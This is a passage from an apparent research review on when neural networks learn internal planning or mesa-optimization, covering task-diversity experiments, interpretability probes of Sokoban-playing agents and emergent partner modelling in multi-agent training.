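| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

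With four kinds of task, search barely beats heuristics alone, but with 20 it doubles the total. By 20 kinds, the whole training budget goes into building the optimizer, so x can't rise any further.

More training on the same tasks instead reduces the relative advantage of search. If P rises to 400 while N stays at 20, the best x is still 10, and search gives 25 bits per task against 20 for heuristics alone. Its advantage falls from 100% to 25% because more training is available for each kind of task.

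The example also assumes that even a very weak optimizer is useful, but a search procedure may not help until most of its parts are in place. If the first working version took 16 bits to build, so that f(x) = 16 + x², search would not help until there were more than eight kinds of task. Even then, gradient descent might not find a working search procedure, because it makes small changes that each have to improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability.

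Their second argument, based on compression, explains why weight decay might favour planning, and it can apply even without varied tasks. A network trained on only one very long maze might still learn to search, because a program that finds a path through any maze can take less space than a list of every turn. A limit on running time or a penalty on long reasoning would instead favour ready-made heuristics. If the two arguments are right, developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by building many systems, each restricted to a few tasks.

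### What the critics disputed

Hubinger and colleagues also posted this part of their work online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, and readers disputed several of its assumptions in the comments. One commenter thought that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, given a large enough network and enough training. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, was known to play well without its tree search. A defender of the argument estimated that it played at about International Master level without search, well below the full program, and suspected that the network was doing some searching internally. The dispute is hard to settle from behaviour, because a network that plays well without a hand-written search could be relying on heuristics or searching internally.

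The same commenter objected that search only generalizes well if the searcher knows which options it has, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. AlphaZero had the rules of the game, which gave it a perfect simulator. The agents that OpenAI and DeepMind trained to play the video games Dota and StarCraft had no such simulator and did not use AlphaZero's approach. They played well with most of the optimization apparently done during training. The objection applies to most real tasks, where a long search based on a poor model of the world may do worse than a good habit.

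A third dispute was about f, the amount of training it takes to build an optimizer. The toy model assumes that f is about the same however many kinds of task there are, because a search procedure looks much the same in any environment. The commenter replied that practical optimizers rely on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a set of points is easy if the connections between them are one-way and never form a loop, but very hard in general. The defender conceded that f would vary somewhat, but expected tasks to differ more in how much optimization they need.

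The toy model's conclusion depends heavily on who is right. If f(x) grows in proportion to N and equals x² when N is 4, greater variety would no longer favour a stronger optimizer. The best x would be 2 for both four and 20 kinds of task, and at N = 20 search would raise the total from 5 bits to 6 instead of 10.

Another reader questioned the assumption that each kind of task needs its own policy. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, did well on many tasks with a single policy, predicting the next token. When tasks overlap this much, training one set of habits can improve performance on all of them, so N overstates how thinly training is spread.

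### The hash game

One commenter proposed a game as an example of a task that heuristics can't handle. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a piece of text. After each move, the text changes into its SHA-256 hash, a string that changes unpredictably if even one letter of the input changes. Player 1 wins if the first bit of the string is 1 after ten turns. No rule of thumb can distinguish a good position from a bad one, so it seems a player must work through the possible moves.

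The defender of heuristics agreed, but replied that the claim was only about "realistic" tasks, a category they could not yet define. That restriction protects the claim from the counterexample but makes it vague. The counterexample is also weaker than it looks, because the game always starts from an empty string. There are only 1,023 positions in which a player has to move, and a network could memorize the right move in each. A one-player version that starts from a random string prevents this. Even then, the game is evidence only that some tasks reward search, not that training on them would produce it, because gradient descent might never find a network that can both compute the hash and search through the moves.

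The commenter then suggested machine learning itself as a realistic task that needs search. The reply was that humans, and networks trained to learn, learn reasonably well without doing anything that clearly counts as search. Most of the later experiments are about this kind of learning.

### From memorizing tasks to learning them

In an early experiment, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, 2022) made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task mixed up the pixels in its own way and reassigned the ten labels, so a digit labelled "7" in one task might be labelled "2" in another. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to label an image after seeing a series of labelled images from the same task. Its parameters stayed fixed during testing, so any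 improvement over the series was in-context adaptation.

With few training tasks, the network memorized them and did not improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which of those tasks it was facing. It began to learn unfamiliar tasks only after training on at least 8,192 of them. It could then learn to sort pictures of clothing, although it had trained only on digits. After 99 examples it labelled 62% of the clothing correctly, compared with 51% for an ordinary network that updated its parameters after each example. On photographs of objects and animals it reached only 19%, about twice the rate of random guessing.

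Training on too many tasks could prevent this learning. In one run, the network made almost no progress for about 35,000 training steps and then suddenly improved. With more tasks, these plateaus lasted longer, and some runs were still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using the same label assignment for part of every batch, which gave the network something easy to memorize first. This is a real case of the reachability problem, since a better procedure existed but training took a long time to reach it.

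In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied the shift more precisely, using tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers that determined how to turn eight inputs into one output, with some random noise added to the output. A transformer saw up to 16 examples and had to predict the outputs.

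They compared it with two ideal methods. The first averages all the training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The second, ridge regression, estimates the hidden numbers directly from the examples. Suppose each task is a single slope, and the training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3. If a new task has a slope of 5, the first method will settle on 3, while the second will get close to 5 with enough examples.

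The transformer behaved like the memorizing method when trained on few tasks and like ridge regression when trained on many. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for the main network, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller one. Below the threshold, more training data per task made the network more like the memorizing method and worse at new tasks. Above it, more data per task made the network better at new tasks, even though the set of training tasks stayed the same.

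Hubinger and colleagues' model fits the first of these results but not the second. In the model, the network takes whichever mix of habits and search does best in training. Above the threshold, the memorizing method would still have scored slightly better on the training tasks, yet training did not produce it. This suggests that a built-in bias towards simpler solutions influenced the result, as in the compression argument. Weight decay also lowered the threshold, although it made the network less accurate. Making the small network larger raised its threshold, perhaps because a larger network has more room to memorize.

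*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) later found the same shift in several settings, including one based on drawing balls from urns. The number of tasks is a poor measure of their variety, so *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) instead measured how much of the range of possible tasks the training covered. Suppose every possible task is a point on a globe, and a network trains only on tasks within a certain angle of the north pole. Networks could handle tasks near the south pole once that angle reached about 120 degrees, which covers three quarters of an ordinary globe's surface. The threshold stayed near 120 degrees regardless of how many numbers described each task.

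*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) uses another definition of diversity, based on the underlying structure that tasks share. Greater diversity made training faster because the network learned the common structure first, then learned the differences between tasks much more quickly. Kirsch and colleagues had found that more tasks could delay learning. The two results need not conflict, because Kirsch and colleagues used randomly scrambled images, where learning one task helps little with another.

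The thresholds can't be applied directly to current language models. MiMo-V2-Flash's 120,000 programming environments have little in common with lists of eight numbers, and nobody knows how many of the environments are different enough to count as separate tasks.

### Learning in context is not the same as planning

A network that performs ridge regression has learned a way to learn, so it counts as learned optimization in the broad sense. It needn't be a mesa-optimizer, because a fixed formula gives the answer without comparing candidates. Some researchers have proposed that transformers internally carry out something like gradient descent, which would be closer to search. But Raventós and colleagues noted that this had not yet been shown in trained networks, and their experiments compared only the networks' predictions.

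An agent that walks into a dead end in a maze and avoids it on the next attempt has learned in context. It could do this with a rule as simple as "repeat what was rewarded and try something new otherwise". An agent that sees the whole maze, compares the routes and avoids the dead end on its first attempt has planned.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tested task diversity on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, trained in a simulated 3D world with hidden rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a new object. AdA got several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory from one attempt to the next.

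On more than 80% of unfamiliar tasks, AdA scored higher when it had more attempts, although its parameters no longer changed. It also improved about as quickly as human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. People could solve a task that required using one object to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations were extremely rare in its training.

The team measured the effect of variety by comparing a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds and 50,000 games) with a pool of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher, and the gap was wider for the larger of two network sizes. Even the smaller pool contained thousands of times as many tasks as the thresholds in the earlier experiments, so variety can keep helping well beyond the point where a network stops memorizing. AdA also did much better when it trained on tasks near the limit of its ability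 than when it trained on tasks drawn at random from the pool.

The team describes AdA's behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration", because it tried different combinations of objects until one worked and then repeated the solution more efficiently. An agent might do this by planning or by following a learned routine for trying untested combinations. AdA contained a component that predicted rewards and its own actions a few steps ahead, but the designers built that component in, so its presence isn't evidence that varied tasks made the network develop one.

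### Language models that learn from their own attempts

Recent research has extended this kind of adaptation to language models through in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model with fixed parameters improves at a task by reading a record of its earlier actions and rewards. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a body of theory in which the transformer runs a reinforcement learning algorithm internally as it processes this record.

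At least one version of in-context reinforcement learning may have a simpler explanation. In the "direct" version, the prompt contains the model's raw attempts and their rewards, without any summary. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) concludes that this is closer to ordinary learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. If so, a model may improve mostly by imitating what is already in its prompt, which requires neither searching through plans nor much exploration.

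*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses a method called ORBIT to train a language model over repeated attempts at games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on others, including Mastermind and mazes. The rules differ so much that a strategy for one game is of little use in another, which makes this a stricter test than new versions of a familiar game. But the model's pretraining data probably included a good deal about Mastermind, so a good score could come partly from human strategies learned there rather than from a general ability that the training games produced.

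Task diversity can also have drawbacks when training continues. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents moved around a grid and combined objects in the right order to make a target object. They trained on ten sets of tasks in turn, and their parameters kept changing throughout. The researchers varied the number of map layouts and the number of recipe structures in each set.

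With 16 of each, the agents' success rate rose from 69% at the end of the first set to 94% at the end of the last. With 256 of each, they started every new set at about the level they had reached on the previous one but then barely improved, and they finished the last set at 81%. Their success on the first set still rose from 77% to 93% without further practice on it. The agents seem to have kept improving at what all the tasks had in common while getting worse at adjusting to what was new. Larger networks, transformers and three continual-learning methods did not remove the plateau.

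This result casts some doubt on the idea that more variety always favours a more flexible agent. The rules for combining objects never changed, so an agent that had learned them and could plan should have handled new recipes about as well as old ones, unless the new recipes used combinations it had rarely seen. But the experiment measured success rates, not what the networks computed, so it can't rule out that they did some planning.

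### Must a general agent contain a model of the world?

An agent can only plan well if it can predict what its actions will do, as the critics of the toy model pointed out. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned, at least implicitly, a world model, which is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

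The theorem covers environments with a limited number of states, in which the agent can see the current state, reach every state from every other, and rely on the probabilities staying the same. Suppose the agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below that of the best possible agent. If an action leads to some state with probability p, then anyone who can observe the agent's choices can estimate p with

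error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.5 and an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one. If the agent can handle goals of up to 11 steps, the error is at most about 0.32. If it can handle goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.1. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

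The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals when it can't achieve both. A competent agent will usually start on the one that is more likely to succeed, so its choice reveals something about the probabilities. Enough of these choices narrow down each probability. An agent that only pursues immediate results doesn't need a world model, and Richens and colleagues proved that no method could recover the probabilities from its choices.

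They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. Its average error was low even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

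Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could "explain away" theories that attribute advanced cognition to uncertain food supplies or, as Dunbar does, to complex social life. The goals in the proof are simple navigation problems for one agent, and an animal that had to solve them without practice would need a world model whether or not it lived in a group. This counts against the claim that social life is necessary for a world model, but it doesn't make the biological theories redundant, because they are meant to explain why some lineages faced these demands more than others. A monkey choosing between distant fruit trees, for example, is pursuing the kind of multi-step goal that the theorem requires.

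The theorem partly answers the objection that a network might lack a good enough model to search with, since a sufficiently general agent must contain the necessary information. But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not use this information to plan. For example, it could act from an enormous table listing the best action for every state and goal. An observer could recover the world model from the table's entries, but the agent would only be looking up answers. To find out whether a trained network plans, researchers have to examine what it computes before it acts, as they have done with agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

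## Can a network learn to plan without any other agent present?

At least one network has learned to do this. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle for one player. Researchers have read its plans from its internal activity and changed its behavior by altering those plans.

### Moves that can't be undone

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The version in these experiments has 64 squares, some of them walls, with four boxes and four targets. Moving into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. If the corner isn't a target, the player can no longer solve the level.

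Other mistakes are harder to foresee. Suppose a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and the corridor leads to another box and target. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The player has to push that box aside first, which looks like a bad move even though it is the best one, as when the monkey should start at the distant fruit patch.

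### An agent with no world model

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 computer-generated Sokoban levels. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Training was model-free, meaning the researchers gave the agent neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure, and it learned only which actions tended to bring rewards.

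The network, called a DRC, has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. It updates every square with the same weights, using mainly the numbers for that square and its neighbours. Before each move it runs its three layers three times, then carries its memory over to the next move.

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had not trained on. Three networks with structures designed for planning solved between 56% and 84%. The DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5 percentage points on levels with seven.

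Guez and colleagues also made the trained agent stand still at the start of each level, which gave the network more time to compute before it acted. The agent then solved about 5 percentage points more of the medium-difficulty levels. Extra time should help a network that plans, but it might also help one that is slow to apply rules of thumb. Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour alone, so they could not rule out the second explanation.

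### Reading the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of a DRC agent. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if these plans influence its actions.

They looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one piece of information from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction of the agent's next step onto the square. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square.

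Most squares never hold a box, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, and averaged it over the five possible answers. In the second layer, the box probe scored about 0.93, while a baseline probe given the board instead of the network's activity scored about 0.25. When both probes also covered the eight surrounding squares, the baseline rose to 0.52 and the network probe only to 0.95. The network had evidently computed what would happen at each square and stored the answer there.

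The agent did not seem to store an ordered list of moves. Probes for its action up to ten steps ahead did only modestly better than their baseline.

Bush and colleagues then drew the box probe's predictions as arrows on the board and watched them change. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they joined. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent from reaching the side it needed to push from. A longer route that worked replaced it within a few rounds of computation.

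This is the weakest part of the evidence, because it rests on examples from levels the researchers designed. One route can replace another without the network predicting what was wrong with the first. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the plans did become more accurate when the agent had five extra steps before moving, but a plan can improve without the network explicitly comparing alternatives.

### Changing the plan

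The third criterion is easier to test. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength.

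| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe patterns | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's path, random patterns | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe patterns | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from pattern to pattern, so the first-layer result for boxes is not very impressive. In the third layer, the difference is too large for general disruption to explain.

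Bush and colleagues also tested the agent on 200 levels like the corridor example. It solved none of them unaided but most of them when given extra time. Inserting part of the correct plan let it solve such levels without the extra time, which suggests that the agent normally uses that time to find the plan.

The agent's ability to benefit from extra time also developed alongside its ability to plan. In the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, it began to benefit reliably only once the probes could decode its plans well. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, since many abilities improve early in training.

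### Walking in circles to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and tested it on hard standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

Their interventions had different results from Bush's. When they changed the predicted direction of a box, the agent's action changed to match in 49% of cases on average, or 82% if only one of the alternative directions had to work. Changing the agent's own predicted direction worked only 7% of the time on average. The likely reason, based on the team's later work, is that the agent's own path matters only when it isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues had tested changes to that path on levels where the agent first had to walk to the boxes.

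Early in a level, the agent also sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, although every step lost it points. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that the loops gave it time to plan. During loops, the plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 at the same stage of other episodes. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers retrained it with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced many of the looping steps with standing still. Together, these results are good evidence that training had rewarded the agent for delaying moves it couldn't take back.

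### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to work out much of the procedure from the network's weights. They didn't need probes, because individual channels of the network's memory, each holding one number for every square, directly represent movement in one direction. A high value for a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

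Suppose a box is in column 1 of an empty row and its target is in column 5. In simplified form, the procedure goes as follows:

1. The network raises the "right" value near the box, in column 1, and next to the target, in column 4.
2. One set of weights copies the value a square forward, to column 2, and another copies it a square backward, to column 3. The two halves now form a complete route.
3. If there is a wall in column 3, the network puts a negative value there. The same weights carry it back along the row and erase the route.
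4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the classification by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. This lowered the share of levels solved by 58% when done to the 59 channels that hold routes and by 11% when done to the 37 others. Doing it to a random 37 of the route channels still lowered the share by 41%, so the larger number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The team also found the main components in four other networks it had trained separately.

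The weights that copy a value to the next square encode where a push will move a box, so they form part of a world model. The network uses this model to plan, which Richens and colleagues' theorem did not establish either way for agents in general.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

The team has described the agent in different ways. *Pacing outside the box*, a post announcing the team's copy of the network, called the agent a mesa-optimizer. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. The researchers had found no representation of a plan's value, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones on which A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. The 2025 paper says that the agent settles the question of whether mesa-optimizers exist, and treats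 the strength of a route's activation as the route's value.

That claim is reasonable under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the network represents competing routes at the same time and selects between them. But its objective is hard to separate from its procedure. Although the training reward penalised every step, the activations do not measure a route's length. The network usually selects shorter routes because their two halves meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The agent plans how to join boxes to targets, and there is no evidence that it could use the same mechanism for a different goal.

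### Many levels, or mistakes that last?

Sokoban shows that a network can learn to plan internally without rivals or partners. It is less clear what led it to plan, because the game has both a great many layouts and irreversible mistakes.

Guez and colleagues tested how the number of training levels affects performance by cutting it from 900,000 to 10,000 and then to 1,000. They compared the usual DRC with a smaller one that had a single layer and ran it once per move. With 10,000 levels, the larger network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the smaller one did 33.5 points worse. With 1,000, the networks solved fewer levels even among those they had trained on. An agent that never solves a level gets little reward to learn from, and Guez and colleagues think a large set contains enough easier levels to lead the agent towards the hard ones.

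More levels helped, but partly by making learning easier, which isn't the benefit Hubinger and colleagues describe in their argument about varied tasks. Their argument about running time fits these results better. The larger network had only about 17% more parameters but did three times as much computation per move, and its performance depended less on whether it had trained on the level. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, by contrast, the larger network needed more tasks before it stopped memorizing. Extra size may help a network generalize when it adds rounds of computation, not just room to store answers.

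These tests measured only success rates. Bush's and Taufeeque's teams examined the internals of agents trained on the full 900,000 levels, so their results can't show whether agents trained on fewer levels also plan. Applying the same probes to an agent trained on 1,000 levels would be a simple and useful experiment.

Some evidence suggests that irreversible moves mattered. On levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. To test this properly, researchers could let the player pull boxes as well as push them, keep the number of levels the same, and see whether the agent still planned.

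On medium levels, the benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training and later slowly declined, while on hard levels it lasted. The decline resembles a prediction of Hubinger and colleagues' model, in which more training on the same tasks reduces the advantage of search over ready-made rules. But Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the agent got better at judging when to pause, in which case it was planning as much as before.

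### What a network shaped like a grid can't show

The DRC is unusually well suited to this puzzle. Its memory has a place for every square, and a rule for extending a route by one square applies everywhere. Once the network learns that rule, repeating it produces a path. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with a flat list of numbers, the network solved only 74% of levels, and a flat network did not benefit from extra time. Gradient descent can therefore produce a planning procedure, but perhaps only because the designers had built much of the necessary structure into the network.

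Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a ResNet, a network with no memory between moves, whose plans improved from one layer to the next. Memory may therefore not be essential for planning, but that network also processed the board as a grid. In Mini PacMan, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player by a fixed rule, the researchers could read from a DRC which squares it would visit over the next 16 steps. They found little sign that it represented its path for the rest of the episode, perhaps because the ghosts made later steps too uncertain.

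The procedure has limits even in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to accept larger boards and tried it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on larger ones, no matter how much time it had. They later got it to solve a level 40 squares wide by strengthening the weights that extend routes, so it seems to have failed because signals faded along long paths, not because the procedure lacked a step.

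Sokoban also differs from foraging in that the agent sees the whole board. ForageWorld, the simulated environment in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), is closer to foraging. Each episode has a new map of 96 by 96 squares, with food and water in random patches and obstacles that block the agent's view.

Language models don't work on a grid like the Sokoban agent's. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that how far ahead they plan depends on the task, and that they keep information about correct continuations they don't end up using. This suggests that some parts of planning don't depend on a spatial layout. But language models learn from human text, so unlike the Sokoban agent, they can't show that planning can develop without any social input.

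## When do agents trained with others learn to model them?

The Sokoban agent could plan, but unlike Humphrey's social animals, it had no other agents to predict. The counterpart of this social ability in a network is an opponent model, an internal representation of another agent's traits, goals or policy. In cooperative tasks, it is called a partner model. Engineers have built such models into networks for years. More recent experiments show that networks can also develop them when trained on reward alone, but only under certain conditions.

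### Other agents as part of the environment

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that training with another agent doesn't by itself require a model of it. If the other agent follows a fixed policy, then in any given state

chance of an outcome = sum over the other agent's moves of (chance of that move × chance of the outcome if it makes that move)

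Nothing on the right-hand side changes during training, so the learner can treat the other agent as part of the environment, like the monsters in NetHack. Ordinary reinforcement learning is then enough.

Suppose an agent takes penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who dives left 70% of the time. It will learn to shoot right without representing the goalkeeper. Now suppose it faces one of two goalkeepers at random, one who always dives left and one who always dives right. The agent can always score if it works out which goalkeeper it is facing, but otherwise it scores only half the time. But if one goalkeeper dives left 70% of the time and the other 90%, shooting right is best against both, and the agent gains nothing by telling them apart.

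He and colleagues tested a case like the two opposite goalkeepers, using a simple soccer game on a grid. In each game, the opponent either attacked or defended. A network trained only against attackers averaged 0.90 against them, and one trained only against defenders averaged −0.27 against attackers. A network that trained against both, treating the opponent as part of the environment, scored 0.81 against attackers. Adding a separate network to represent the opponent raised this to about 0.87. All of these agents did about equally well against defenders, so the extra network helped only against attackers, where the ordinary network had compromised between the two styles.

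### Models that engineers build in

He et al. gave their agent a separate place to store information about its opponent. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) instead had the agent reuse its own policy. After each move by the other player, the agent searched for the goal that would have made its own policy choose the same move.

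One of their tests was a cooperative game with 12 coins in three colours. Each player had a secret colour, and at the end both received

reward = (coins of one player's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

If the pair collects four coins of each player's colour and none of the third colour, each player gets 16 + 16 = 32. If they collect three of each player's colour and two of the third, each gets 9 + 9 − 4 = 14. So a player should help collect its partner's colour, which it has to infer from the coins the partner picks up.

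Agents with the built-in search for goals learned to do this, although not perfectly. Agents without it learned to collect their own colour but picked up as many coins of the third colour as of their partner's. This was true even of agents with an added component that predicted the partner's next move correctly about half the time. The partner's secret colour clearly affected the reward, but these agents didn't learn to use it. This is another example of the reachability problem, and it shows that agents may not learn to model others even when they have good reason to.

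Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network to predict other agents' behaviour by observing them, without interacting with them. One part of the network summarised an agent's behaviour in past episodes, another summarised its behaviour so far in the current one, and a third used both summaries to predict what it would do next. The network learned that agents can act on false beliefs, for example when an object has moved while they couldn't see it. This shows that a network can learn a model of others when it is trained to predict them, but it doesn't test whether interacting with other agents would produce such a model.

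### Early signs of models that nobody built in

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, looked for models of other agents in agents that had no special component for building them. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each. A linear probe of one agent's internal activity predicted which landmark another agent would end up covering with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. A linear probe given only the agent's observations did worse, so the network had made the information easier for a linear probe to extract.

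These figures come from a version of training in which the researchers shuffled the agents' roles every episode. Without shuffling, the agents developed favourite landmarks. In one run, when each agent covered a different landmark, one agent took the same landmark 99% of the time. When the researchers paired that agent with two scripted agents that left its favourite free, the three covered every landmark in 78% of episodes. When the scripted agents left a different landmark free, the success rate fell to 5% or less. Agents that always train with the same partners can rely on habits, so they have little reason to work out what their partners intend.

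*IRumAI* (2026) also provides some evidence, from a network that learned to play Indian rummy, a competitive game in which each player holds 13 hidden cards. Researchers trained a linear probe to guess the opponent's hand from the network's activity in 6,000 games. The 13 cards the probe ranked as most likely included 47% of the opponent's hand, or about six cards, while card counting found about five. The network's advantage over card counting seems to come from the opponent's choices of which cards to pick up and throw away. This is still a fairly weak form of opponent modelling, because a hand of cards is part of the game's state rather than a trait of the player.

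### Cooking with unfamiliar partners

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) reports the most informative experiment on this question. The experiment used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible. The two jobs are preparing ingredients and serving soup.

The agent trained with many partners that differed in how long they had to wait between actions at each job, from one time step to nine. A partner that waits two steps when preparing and nine when serving is much more useful as a preparer. The agent couldn't observe these waiting times directly, but it had an extra action that set its partner's job. The partners were fixed networks that did not learn.

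The agent was a recurrent network, which carries a memory (its hidden state) from one time step to the next. Nothing in its design was specific to modelling others. It was rewarded for delivering soups and, during the first third of training, for steps such as putting onions in the pot, but not for predicting its partner. The researchers then tested it with partners whose combinations of speeds it had not encountered.

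They compared this agent with three others, each missing one ingredient.

| Agent | Memory | Training partners | Can assign the partner's job | How well probes read the partner's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Yes | Many | Yes | Best |
| One partner only | Yes | One | Yes | Less well |
| No influence | Yes | Many | No | Worst |
| No memory | No | Many | Yes | Not tested |

Across five kitchen layouts, the full version delivered more soup than the agents that had no memory or trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at. Linear probes predicted the partner's speeds from the hidden state no better than chance at the start of an episode, but they became more accurate as the episode went on, as one would expect if the agent was learning about its partner from experience.

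The agents that could not assign jobs had trained with the full range of partners, yet their hidden states contained less information about a partner's speed than those of agents that had trained with only one partner. Training with many different partners was therefore not enough for agents to learn to model them. A partner's speed mattered much more to an agent that could act on it by moving a slow server to preparing ingredients.

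Lack of opportunity probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers switched the partner's job partway through so that agents without influence could observe it at both. But influence may have made the partner's speed easier for probes to infer. An agent that assigns jobs may keep its own decision in memory, and if it usually gives partners the job they are faster at, a probe can partly infer their speed from that decision. The hidden state might then contain something closer to "keep this partner on serving" than an estimate of the partner's speed. That would still be information about the partner, but a less detailed model than the probe results suggest.

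The agent's own speed also mattered. It had to wait two steps between actions, and the researchers report that when they made it faster, it learned a policy that ignored its partner's abilities. Presumably a fast enough cook can do most of the work itself.

### Changing partners, and agents that cannot see

Mon-Williams and colleagues also tested whether agents could adjust to a new partner mid-episode. In training, the partner's speeds had a 50% chance of changing during an episode. In testing, they always changed at step 300 of 600, so that the partner became slow at the job it had been fast at and fast at the other. Soup production recovered after the change in all three layouts tested, and the agent moved its partner to the other job. Its hidden state also came to resemble the states recorded with partners that had been fast at that job all along. The agent's parameters stayed fixed,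 so this was in-context adaptation.

In another experiment, "blind" agents could not see their partners. They received information only about their own square, including their position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. The partners only prepared ingredients, and they varied in how often they acted at random instead of in how fast they worked. The agent had to work out how much of the preparing to do itself.

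Blind recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerge even in blind agents, but this evidence is weaker than the rest because it consists of scores rather than probes. An agent trained with both good and bad partners might learn a cautious routine that works reasonably well with either. The low score without memory is also hard to interpret, since a blind agent needs memory just to track what is in the pot.

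### What a probe can find in an untrained network

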